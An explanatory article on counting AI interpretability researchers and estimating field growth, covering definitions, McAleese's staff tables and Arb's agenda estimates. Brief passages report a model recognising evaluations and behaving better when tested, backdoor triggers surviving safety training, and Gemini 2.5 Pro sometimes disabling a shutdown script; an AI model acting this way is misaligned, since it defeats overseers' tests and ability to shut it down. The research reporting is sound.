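# How many people work on AI interpretability, and how fast the field is growing

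## What interpretability research is, and who counts as doing it

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does, by studying its inputs, outputs or internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that studies a model's internal computations. It examines the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular input. The field exists because engineers don't write the rules a modern AI model follows. They set up a training procedure and supply large amounts of data, and the model learns its own ways of solving problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it did not understand how its models do most of what they do.

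There is no census of people who work on AI interpretability. Published estimates of their number differ several-fold, partly because they use different definitions.

### What the researchers do

When you ask a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". It might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Both methods give the same answer, so we can't tell from the output alone which one the model used.

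Anthropic's researchers look inside models for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept, and for circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an example they found, in which a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The researchers tested this account by replacing the "Texas" representation with one for "California", and the model answered "Sacramento", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. If the model had relied on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have changed its answer.

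A result like this depends on a lot of less visible work. Most single neurons in Anthropic's language models responded to a mix of unrelated concepts, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons with a clearer meaning, called features. Amodei said this had produced over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, and suspected that even a small model holds a billion or more concepts. Some people write the software that extracts and labels these features. Others test whether the tools are useful. In one Anthropic exercise, a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it, some of them with interpretability tools. It is unclear whether all these people count as interpretability researchers.

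### Why people want the number

A funder considering another grant wants to know how many people already work in the field, since the tenth person on a problem usually adds more than the five-hundredth. Someone considering the career wants to compare the number of jobs with the number of people seeking them. For a laboratory, the number of people working on each kind of problem is often more useful, because it suggests which problems other teams have neglected.

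Advice about staffing the field differs. Amodei urged rival companies to put more resources into interpretability, wrote that the field needed many more academics, and called it an ideal time to join, in an essay that also advertised jobs on his own company's interpretability team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team worried more about how researchers were distributed across problems. It judged that a newcomer could have far more impact by studying models that reason at length than by working on sparse autoencoders, where many people already worked. But the team found it "pretty hard to tell" whether the attempt to reverse-engineer whole models was overcrowded, which a funder would want to know.

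### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Anyone counting must decide whether to include all of interpretability or only the mechanistic part. That would be easy if people agreed on the word. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it:

- **Narrow technical:** research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a model, linking input to output through its intermediate representations.
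- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research that comes out of the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research at all, especially on language models.

The Dallas experiment qualifies under all four meanings. A linguist who shows that certain activations correlate with verbs qualifies under the broad technical and broad cultural meanings. Some researchers want a standard stricter than all four, which would require a complete causal path from input to output, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field, including some of its best-known results.

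The cultural meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" arose by historical accident. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, were publishing analyses of the insides of neural models by 2016 and started their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. This approach was new within computer vision. Olah's group then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, which NLP researchers had already been analyzing for years.

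The people who followed often came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and some who found it complained in public that it was reinventing their methods. By then it was hard to tell the two communities apart by their methods. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's team, classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not a well-known paper that uses it. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers between the two communities by the lead authors' networks and backgrounds rather than by method.

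A list compiled from safety forums and safety training programmes will miss most interpretability researchers in NLP. A count of people who use the label "mechanistic interpretability" can overstate growth, because some of them were already doing the work before they adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers taking it up as students asked for advisors in mechanistic interpretability and funders offered grants for it. A researcher who did the same work in 2021 and 2024 could therefore be counted as new to the field after changing a job description. Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence consists of public posts, grant programmes and workshop line-ups, which is enough to show that NLP researchers were adopting the label but not how many did.

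Later accounts disagree about how far the drift has gone. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found that academia had not broadly adopted the term, and Amodei complained of cultural resistance to the field among academics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described once-scattered communities as increasingly converging under the term. Both views could be right if use of the term changed over time or differs between departments.

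Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions, which their companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes in detail. The explanation must concern the neural network rather than the wider system around it, refer to real entities inside the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and yield testable predictions. The community still shares no formal definition of a mechanistic description, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

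The field's own workshops have, if anything, loosened their definitions. The organisers of the 2024 workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference, wrote about reverse engineering the algorithms that neural networks implement. The next, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at the NeurIPS conference, invited any paper that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it, and promised to take an "expansive view". In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proposal for the third, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno described the subject as the study of how neural networks function. A one-line description in a workshop proposal is not a considered definition, but a broader scope could account for part of any growth in attendance or submissions.

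### Probing, steering and data attribution

In their survey, Barez and colleagues offer the most usable test for individual methods. They count work as mechanistic if it examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to support causal claims. Three popular methods do not clearly meet that test.

Probing means training a small classifier on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Under Barez and colleagues' test, probing alone is therefore not mechanistic, but it becomes mechanistic when the researcher uses what the probe found to intervene on the model. Plain probes can still be valuable. Barez and colleagues cite models trained with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger,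 but a simple probe could tell almost perfectly whether it was active. It would be odd to exclude the people who built that probe from a count of researchers in a field meant to make AI safer.

In steering, a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations. In Anthropic's well-known "Golden Gate Claude", researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Steering intervenes on a model's internals, but whether it explains anything depends on its purpose. The same operation can test a hypothesis about what a feature does or just suppress an unwanted behaviour.

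Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Barez and colleagues judge that it generally fails their test for mechanistic interpretability, since many of its methods bypass the model's intermediate representations. They give it a chapter anyway because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis, which they use to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from before searching the training data to check it. Data attribution belongs in a count of interpretability as a whole, though probably not in a count of the mechanistic part.

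### From "and" to "or"

A Google DeepMind post in December 2025 again changed what counts as interpretability research. After years of trying to reverse-engineer models completely, the researchers were disappointed with the progress and announced a turn to what they call pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and solving them with the simplest method that works.

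An appendix defines "mechanistic" work as work about model internals, and "interpretability" as work that aims to understand or explain behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability in the older sense meets both criteria, but the team now includes work that meets either one in its scope.

Two of its examples fit the new definition but not the old one. In the first, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that awareness, misbehaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8%. The old definition excluded this work because its purpose was to control the model, even though it used the model's internals. In the second, Google DeepMind's own team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut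 it down. They read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown did. The model then complied every time. This work fell outside the old definition because the team reached their explanation without examining the model's internals.

The team acknowledges that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and considers the label unimportant. That seems right for deciding what to work on, but the label matters a great deal for counting researchers, because a team can change most of its work without changing its name or its staff. It is unclear how far the field has followed. The team thought that most of its colleagues still preferred curiosity-driven basic science, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed their 2026 workshop around the debate between the pragmatic and ambitious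 camps. Some people counting the field handle the change by separating the two. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), for instance, lists pragmatic interpretability as its own research agenda, meaning a line of research with a shared aim and method.

### Motives, jobs and hours

Even after fixing the subject matter, a counter must decide which people to include. Many published counts come from people interested in technical AI safety, the scientific and engineering work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and they include only those who share that aim. Many interpretability researchers have other motives. Barez and colleagues mention curiosity and the hope of learning something new from a model that has mastered chess or Go. Staff pages don't list motives, and two people tracing the same circuit may have different ones. In practice, a counter relies on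 signs such as who funded the work and where it was published, which brings the count close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow cultural meaning.

Official statisticians settled some of the remaining choices long ago. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international rulebook for measuring research, separates researchers, technicians and other supporting staff, and distinguishes an organisation's employees from outside personnel. It also distinguishes headcount, the number of people regardless of how much of their time they give, from full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. UNESCO's *Goal 9* indicator compares countries by the number of FTE researchers per million inhabitants.

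People who work on interpretability don't always fit these categories. The field depends on custom software, so research and engineering overlap, and Anthropic recruits both researchers and engineers for its interpretability team. A professor may supervise six students, only one of whom works on interpretability. Fellows, newcomers who spend weeks or months doing research under a mentor, also do work that a count should include. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits participants in its fellowship with leading the release of the software behind experiments like the Dallas one. Several of the projects that Google DeepMind's post presents as good examples came from MATS, a fellowship in which Google DeepMind researchers serve as mentors. Counting a three-month fellow as a full person overstates the size of the field, so FTE is a better measure than headcount if someone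 knows the hours. Usually nobody knows them for volunteers and independent researchers. A fellow can also be counted twice if both the programme and the host laboratory list them.

### One laboratory, three counts

How many of the ten people on a hypothetical laboratory's website count as interpretability researchers depends on the definition. The narrow definition includes only employed researchers who intervene on model internals to explain behaviour. The middle definition includes anyone who researches internals to explain behaviour, including students and fellows. The broad definition uses Google DeepMind's "or" and adds support staff.

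| Person | FTE over the year | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit researcher, worried about AI risk | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Circuit researcher, curious how models do arithmetic | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Probing researcher who never intervenes | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Doctoral student on circuits, half-time | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| Fellow on circuits, three months | 0.25 | no | yes | yes |
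| Steering researcher who suppresses bad behaviour | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Researcher who reads models' written reasoning | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Researcher who searches training data for the source of outputs | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Software engineer | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Operations manager | 1 | no | no | yes |
| **Headcount** | | **2** | **5** | **10** |
| **FTE** | | **2** | **3.75** | **8.75** |

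The same ten people can be counted as two, five or ten, depending on who counts as doing interpretability research. Including only people motivated by safety would reduce the lowest count from two to one. The date of the count also matters, because the group has only nine people outside the fellow's three months.

### Growth rates and doubling times

If a field has N₁ people at one date and N₂ people t years later, its average annual growth rate is

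g = (N₂ / N₁)^(1/t) − 1

The doubling time T is the number of years that growth at this rate takes to multiply the field by two. Setting (1 + g)^T = 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 21% growth a year, the doubling time T is 0.693 divided by 0.191, or about 3.6 years. A field of 100 people would grow to 121 after one year, 146 after two, and 177 after three, and would pass 200 during the fourth year.

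These figures count the people in the field at one time, not how many joined or left. A field that grew from 100 to 121 people may have gained 21 and lost none, or gained 50 and lost 29. The difference would matter to someone looking for a job.

Growth estimates also depend heavily on the starting number, which for a young field is small and poorly known. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that mechanistic interpretability had gone from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The field would have doubled every 18 months if it grew from 20 people to 200, but every nine months if it grew from 5 to 500.

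Both formulas work only if N₁ and N₂ count the same kind of person. Suppose the invented laboratory keeps the same ten people for a year, but the list's compiler switches from "and" to "or" and still leaves out support staff. The count rises from five to eight, so the formulas give 60% growth and a doubling time of about a year and a half, even though the laboratory hired no one.

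## Counting staff organisation by organisation

The most direct way to measure the size of a research field is to list its organisations, estimate how many people work at each, and add up the numbers. Stephen McAleese has done this twice for technical AI safety as a whole, in September 2022 and September 2025. His 2025 table gives each organisation a research category, and the ten in the interpretability category have 122 full-time equivalents between them, about a fifth of the table's total of 604.

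The figure of 122 is a usable first estimate of how many people work at safety-minded organisations known for interpretability, but it is a poor count of the whole field because it leaves out entire teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and nearly all university researchers. The growth rates are even less reliable because they depend mostly on when each organisation began.

### The 2022 count

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which leaves out topics such as bias and self-driving cars. McAleese counted engineers and analysts as researchers. The best evidence for an organisation's size was a web page listing its researchers. McAleese also asked people who worked there, counted the distinct authors of safety publications, and looked at LinkedIn's staff estimates.

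The table has 21 named organisations and a row called "Other". They add up to 277 technical researchers, which McAleese rounded to 300. "Other" is by far the largest row, with 80 people. McAleese first estimated that row by counting authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, but a commenter pointed out that most of the leading authors already worked at listed organisations. McAleese then went through about six months of authors by hand and kept only those who didn't. They included independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programmes such as MATS.

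McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 around the total, calculated by adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds of each row's 95% interval. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because the total would reach either end only if every row were wrong in the same direction. Combining independent errors in the usual way, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a range of roughly 200 to 375. But some errors are surely shared. If McAleese's definition of safety research was too strict, for example, every row would be too low. Neither range accounts for organisations missing from the list.

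Other estimates from 2022 were mostly lower. McAleese cites estimates from two forum posts, of 100 to 200 and about 150 full-time technical researchers, and Benjamin Todd's rough calculation of ten groups with ten researchers each. In January 2023, Hilton raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 FTEs to 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* The new figure agrees with McAleese's total for technical and non-technical work combined.

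### The 2025 count

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and writes reports, to find organisations, and also used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. McAleese then estimated each organisation's size from the team page on its website, LinkedIn and its published work. The final number for each was "an intuitive guess based on this information". This time McAleese gave no intervals or confidence ratings for individual organisations.

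The first version gave a total of 645 FTEs, 620 of them at active organisations. A reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese said this was a mistake, and the corrected table has one row with 30 FTEs. The corrected total is 629, or 604 without the 25 FTEs at three groups that McAleese lists as closed in 2024. The post still gives the number of organisations as 70, though the corrected table has 69 rows. The error didn't affect the interpretability figure, because Apart is in a miscellaneous category.

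McAleese fitted exponential curves to the yearly numbers from 2010 to 2025. The number of organisations grew by 24% a year, doubling about every 3.2 years, and the number of FTEs grew by 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. The 2022 post had estimated 28% growth in researchers, and its model predicted 484 for 2025. McAleese calls 604 the "true value" and puts the error at about 20%.

The forecast was too low partly because of its starting point. The 2022 curve was at roughly 200 researchers in that year, well below McAleese's own total of 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have given 581 in 2025, only 4% below the new count of 604. But the new count is another estimate by the same person, from a much longer list, so we can use it to check the forecast only if the two lists have the same scope.

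### How much of the increase is a longer list

Going from 277 to 604 in three years is growth of 30% a year, but the two tables differ in what they cover, and matching them row by row gives a different result.

| Where the 604 FTEs of 2025 work | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Organisations that the 2022 list also names | 215 |
| Other groups with a founding date of 2022 or earlier | 151 |
| Other groups with a founding date of 2023 or later | 238 |

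The nineteen organisations named in both lists had 192 researchers in 2022 and 215 in 2025, counting zero for the three that closed. That is growth of 12%, or about 4% a year. Anthropic and Apart together added 51 researchers, while the other seventeen lost a total of 28. Some of this change may be counting error. McAleese's figure for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at Berkeley, fell from 25 to 10, and a researcher there says the new figure is far too low.

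The 151 FTEs in the middle row work at groups that already existed in 2022 but that McAleese's technical list didn't name, such as MATS (20 FTEs), the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) and the research centre Constellation (18). Some of these people were probably in the "Other" row in 2022, and some of the jobs are new. The rest were doing the same work in 2022 but McAleese hadn't found them yet, so counting them as new overstates the field's growth.

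One LessWrong commenter noticed the same pattern in the graphs, where McAleese's estimate for 2016 rose from below 50 in the old post to above 100 in the new one. The commenter suggested that each update adds people who had already been in the field for years, so the true number might be 50–100% higher than the current count. That would put the 2025 total at about 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the new list included more organisations, but that a change in the model had also raised the early figures.

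The 2025 table also has no "Other" row, so apart from a couple of individuals with their own rows, it leaves out independent researchers, who made up 29% of the 2022 total. If the 2022 count left them out too, it would be 197, and growth to 604 would be 45% a year rather than 30%. Leaving them out only in 2025 makes growth look too slow, but the longer list makes it look too fast, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out.

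### The ten interpretability organisations

The 2022 table has no research categories, so an interpretability total is possible only for 2025. These are the ten organisations:

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
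| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

Anthropic, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research nonprofit Transluce account for 84 of the 122, so the total depends heavily on three guesses. If McAleese was 25% too low on each of the three and exactly right on the other seven rows, the correct total would be 150. The two university groups, Bau's and Tegmark's, have 17 FTEs between them.

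The table gives each organisation only one category, which suits a small group like Timaeus but not a large laboratory. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability. None of Google DeepMind's 30 do, because its category is miscellaneous. OpenAI's 15 and the 5 at EleutherAI, an open-source research group, don't count either, because their category is the safety of language models. But when a commenter asked what qualified a team for the table, McAleese gave Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example. Its members are therefore included in the 604 FTEs but not in the 122 counted as interpretability.

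The other nine organisations have 82 FTEs. If *a*, *g*, *o* and *e* are the shares of safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and EleutherAI who work on interpretability, the total is

I = 82 + 40*a* + 30*g* + 15*o* + 5*e*

McAleese's categories amount to setting *a* to 1 and the other three shares to 0. Here is what happens under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Interpretability FTEs |
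|---|---|
| Categories as published | 122 |
| All the safety staff of all four organisations | 172 |
| None of them | 82 |
| Half the safety staff of each | 127 |
| 17 people at Anthropic, none at the other three | 99 |

The last row uses the size that Anthropic gave for its interpretability team in April 2024, about a year and a half before McAleese's count. Counting half of each laboratory's safety staff gives almost the same total as the published categories, so 122 might be close to right for this set of organisations. If so, it is because the number of people wrongly included at Anthropic is, by chance, about the same as the number wrongly left out elsewhere.

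McAleese's numbers for the laboratories may also have been too low from the start. One commenter was surprised at how few technical safety researchers the table lists at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese said the estimates came partly from the laboratories' research agendas and publications, and accepted that they could be too low for companies that had grown so fast. McAleese also noted that many more employees might work on safety some of the time, which a list of dedicated teams doesn't include.

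### Why the table can't measure growth

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the size of the field for every year since 2010, but McAleese has only each organisation's size in 2025. The analysis therefore uses the 2025 size for every year since the organisation was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety FTEs every year from 2010, when the company began. McAleese confirmed this method on LessWrong after a commenter, who remembered at most 30 people in the field in 2015, objected to the estimate of about 50 FTEs for that year.

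McAleese's new model puts Anthropic at 40 FTEs in 2022, but the 2022 post estimated 15. Across the whole field, the groups in the 2025 table that existed by 2022 add up to 386 FTEs for that year, compared with McAleese's estimate of 277 at the time. The new total is higher partly because the 2025 list is longer, and partly because the model assumes that young organisations had as many staff in 2022 as in 2025.

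The older post instead assumed that each organisation grew at a constant rate from zero staff at its founding to its current size. In the LessWrong discussion, McAleese suggested that a similar method, with each organisation starting at one FTE, might be more realistic, but warned that it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off. Applying both methods to the ten interpretability organisations shows how much the choice affects the estimates.

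| Year | FTEs if size never changes | FTEs if size grows in a straight line from one |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

Assuming each organisation's size stayed constant, the number of interpretability staff grew by 37% a year between 2023 and 2025. Assuming straight-line growth, it roughly doubled every year. Both columns use the same ten organisations and 2025 staff numbers, so they differ only in what they assume about the years for which the table has no data.

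The constant-size column reflects only when organisations were founded. It jumps from 65 to 122 in 2024 because six of the ten organisations began that year, and it counts all 29 of Goodfire's eventual staff from the start. It shows no growth in 2025, regardless of how many people these organisations hired, because none of those on the list was founded that year. It also starts at zero in 2020, when Olah's group was already at work at OpenAI. Moving all of Google DeepMind's safety staff into the category would fix that, but the column would then show an even less plausible 30 researchers in 2010.

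The straight-line column also has problems. It gives Anthropic one FTE in 2021, although Olah's group had already moved there, and it gives each of the six 2024 organisations one person in its first year. For 2022 it puts Anthropic at about 11, which is much closer to McAleese's estimate of 15 than the constant-size figure of 40 is. That is a reason to prefer it for Anthropic, but not for the others, because the 2022 post doesn't give their earlier sizes.

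This also makes McAleese's two growth rates hard to compare. The estimate for researchers fell from 28% a year in the first post to 21% in the second, but the second model raises the early numbers and leaves the latest one unchanged. That lowers the estimated growth rate even if the field grew as fast as before.

### Did growth slow down in 2025?

One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* questioned the exponential fit because the curves seemed to flatten in 2025, more like an S-curve. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data didn't include organisations that would start later in the year.

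The incomplete year can't be the whole explanation. Organisations that began in 2023 have 136 FTEs and those that began in 2024 have 83, so the total fell between two complete years. The table has five organisations that began in 2025, with 24 FTEs between them, or 32 if scaled up from nine months to twelve.

The flat end of the curve still isn't good evidence of a slowdown. An organisation that began in 2023 had two years to hire before McAleese measured it, while one from early 2025 had a few months. New organisations are also harder to find, especially when the search relies on websites and published work, and the model can't show hiring at older organisations. You would expect this method to produce a flat end even if the field were growing as fast as ever. To find out whether growth had slowed, someone would need to count staff at the same organisations again a year later.

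### Universities, China and people without the label

The most detailed criticism came from Ben, a researcher at CHAI, who said that McAleese had counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Ben expected this to miss a lot of safety research, especially in universities, where people often do the work without calling it AI safety. The count also includes some people at safety organisations who don't work on safety, but Ben thought the undercount was bigger. McAleese agreed, and said the table leaves out, for example, a language model researcher who spends part of the time on new alignment methods and part on ordinary benchmarks. Ben replied that it also leaves out people who work on safety more or less full-time but don't use the label.

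CHAI shows how uncertain a single row can be. In 2022 McAleese found 40 people on its website, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns, and settled on an estimate of 25. The 2025 table lists 10. Ben, who works there, estimated 18 technical FTEs and warned that the website was an imperfect guide because some of the people on it don't work on safety. The guesses for large companies deserve even less confidence, since estimates differ this much for a university group with a public staff page.

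Ben also said many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly call their work AI safety, and gave a Beijing institute as an example. The technical list has one group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs. None of the ten interpretability organisations is Chinese. McAleese replied that the lists were an attempt to find as many organisations as possible and asked for suggestions. Another reader thought dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing, and McAleese promised to look into the ones that reader named.

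These gaps probably matter more for interpretability than for the rest of AI safety, because a search for AI safety organisations is unlikely to find the NLP researchers who study model internals. The table's 17 university FTEs in interpretability come from two groups, both well known to people in AI safety. This method would miss a professor with four students who probe language models for grammar, or a Chinese laboratory that studies model internals to make its products more reliable.

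McAleese considered adding an "other" category for researchers outside the listed organisations. This could change the total substantially, since 80 of the 277 researchers in the 2022 post were in that category, all of them from a single forum.

### Rival counts

Other recent estimates cover AI safety as a whole or a few companies, so they can be used to check McAleese's totals but not the 122. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The 2025 figure is consistent with McAleese's total of 1,100 FTEs, about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. But the growth rates differ. 80,000 Hours puts growth at 3,000% in eight years, which is about 54% a year, while McAleese's constant-size method gives 110 technical FTEs in 2017 and growth of only 24% a year to 2025. Some of that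 gap is because 80,000 Hours doesn't limit its count to technical work, but most of it comes from the 2017 figures. McAleese's 110 includes 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI because the method applies their current staff numbers to 2017.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a much higher estimate of "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI. That estimate may be right, but it covers more than technical research, so it can't be compared with McAleese's 604 to calculate growth.

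Kidd gave a growth rate but no headcount in the November 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. Fellowship applications to MATS were growing 80% a year, while "deployed research talent" was growing only 25% a year, doubling about every three years. The 25% figure is close to McAleese's 21%, but this is only weak support because Kidd doesn't explain how to measure deployed talent and calls the essay a set of hot takes. Kidd also supplied some of the data behind McAleese's list, so the two figures may not be independent.

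Estimates differ most for the companies. A March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), roughly estimated safety staffing at the leading AI companies. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. McAleese counts 85 FTEs at the first three and does not list xAI, which Mentat says had a safety team of only two or three.

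Most of the difference seems to be at OpenAI, where Mentat reports about 200 safety staff and McAleese reports 15. Six months of hiring can't plausibly explain that gap. Mentat points out that the column's definition of a safety role is unclear, and that alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy are different jobs. A moderator who reviews abuse reports could be called a safety employee, but McAleese would have no reason to count that person as a technical researcher. Substituting Olson's number for McAleese's would still raise the technical total by almost half, from 604 to 892, without adding any university researchers.

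## Estimates made research agenda by research agenda

A list of organisations has to put each laboratory in a single category, so McAleese's count of 122 interpretability FTEs includes none at Google DeepMind. Arb Research, a research consultancy, counts by research agenda instead. In its yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety, it lists the agendas people are pursuing and guesses how many FTEs work on each, regardless of employer.

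The estimates for the fourteen interpretability agendas in the 2025 edition add up to 384 to 934 FTEs. This total is probably too high, because some people work on several agendas, but it still suggests a field of several hundred FTEs. The reviews are much less useful for measuring growth, because Arb changed the categories every year.

### How Arb makes the estimates

Gavin, the lead author, started the series in 2023 because most existing overviews of alignment research were too old to be useful. An agenda qualified if Gavin had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Gavin warned that the list probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged readers to object.

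Arb's team spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and about two hours on each of the roughly 70 agendas in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. That time also covered summarising the agenda, finding its papers, critics and funders, and naming some of its researchers, so the FTE estimate may have taken only a few minutes. Both editions used only public information, whereas Gavin also drew on private correspondence in 2023.

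Arb explains in detail how it found papers, but gives no rule for converting papers and names into FTEs. Many of the ranges look like standard bins, such as "1-10" and "10-50", which recur throughout the 2024 estimates. The estimates don't follow the number of papers either. In 2025 Arb listed 44 outputs for sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and 33 for reverse engineering, but gave reverse engineering twice as many FTEs.

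The 2023 list left out academics who don't describe their work as alignment. By 2025 the team was searching the preprint site arXiv for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", and reading everything by about 120 safety researchers, along with forum posts and conference pages. "Interpretability" wasn't one of the search terms, so the team would have had to find a paper on how language models represent grammar some other way. These estimates therefore probably still miss many of the NLP researchers that McAleese missed.

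### The 2023 and 2024 editions

The largest interpretability entry on Gavin's 2023 list was "ambitious mech interp", meaning the attempt to reconstruct a model's algorithms completely, circuit by circuit. Its estimate was "80?", spread over Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the evaluation and interpretability group Apollo, and some smaller organisations. The other entries were much smaller:

- **EleutherAI:** about 12, plus about 50 part-time volunteers.
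- **Activation engineering (steering):** about 15 in one part of the list and about 20 in another.
- **Timaeus**, which studies how structure forms in a model during training: 10.
- **Leap**, a startup selling interpretability tools: 5.
- **Victor Levoso**, an independent researcher: 1.
- **Concept-based interpretability and causal abstractions:** a question mark each.

The numbers add up to 143, but that total counts activation engineering twice. Gavin listed it once as a way to understand models and once as a way to control them, with the same example papers both times. Keeping only the larger figure gives 128. EleutherAI's volunteers would add 5 FTEs if each gave a tenth of their time, or 25 if each gave half. The two entries with question marks would add an unknown number.

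In 2024 the main entry became a catch-all for reverse-engineering models, with an estimate of "100+" and a warning of "lots of overlap with the rest of this section". The rest of the section listed sparse autoencoders at 10–50, concept-based interpretability at 10–100, and EleutherAI at 6. Causal abstractions, Leap, and Simplex (a small group that studies the structures a model needs to predict the future) were at 1–10 each. Those six estimates add up to between 29 and 186.

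It isn't clear whether the 100 in the catch-all entry includes all, some or none of these people. The entries for Timaeus and activation engineering were also open-ended, at "10+?" each. Andrew Saxe's group was listed at 10–50, although only part of its work concerned safety. The 2024 edition therefore supports an estimate of at least 100 people, with no upper limit.

### The fourteen entries of 2025

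For the 2025 edition, Arb divided most current-model research into "black-box" work, which does not look inside the model, and "white-box" work, which the team equates with interpretability. All fourteen white-box entries have an FTE estimate.

| Agenda | What the researchers do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Break a model into circuits and work out what each one computes | 100–200 |
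| Sparse coding | Separate activations into features with clear meanings | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find and watch the activations that represent a concept such as deception | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | Change activations to steer behaviour | 20–100 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use simple tools on concrete safety problems | 30–60 |
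| Other interpretability | Work that fits nowhere else | 30–60 |
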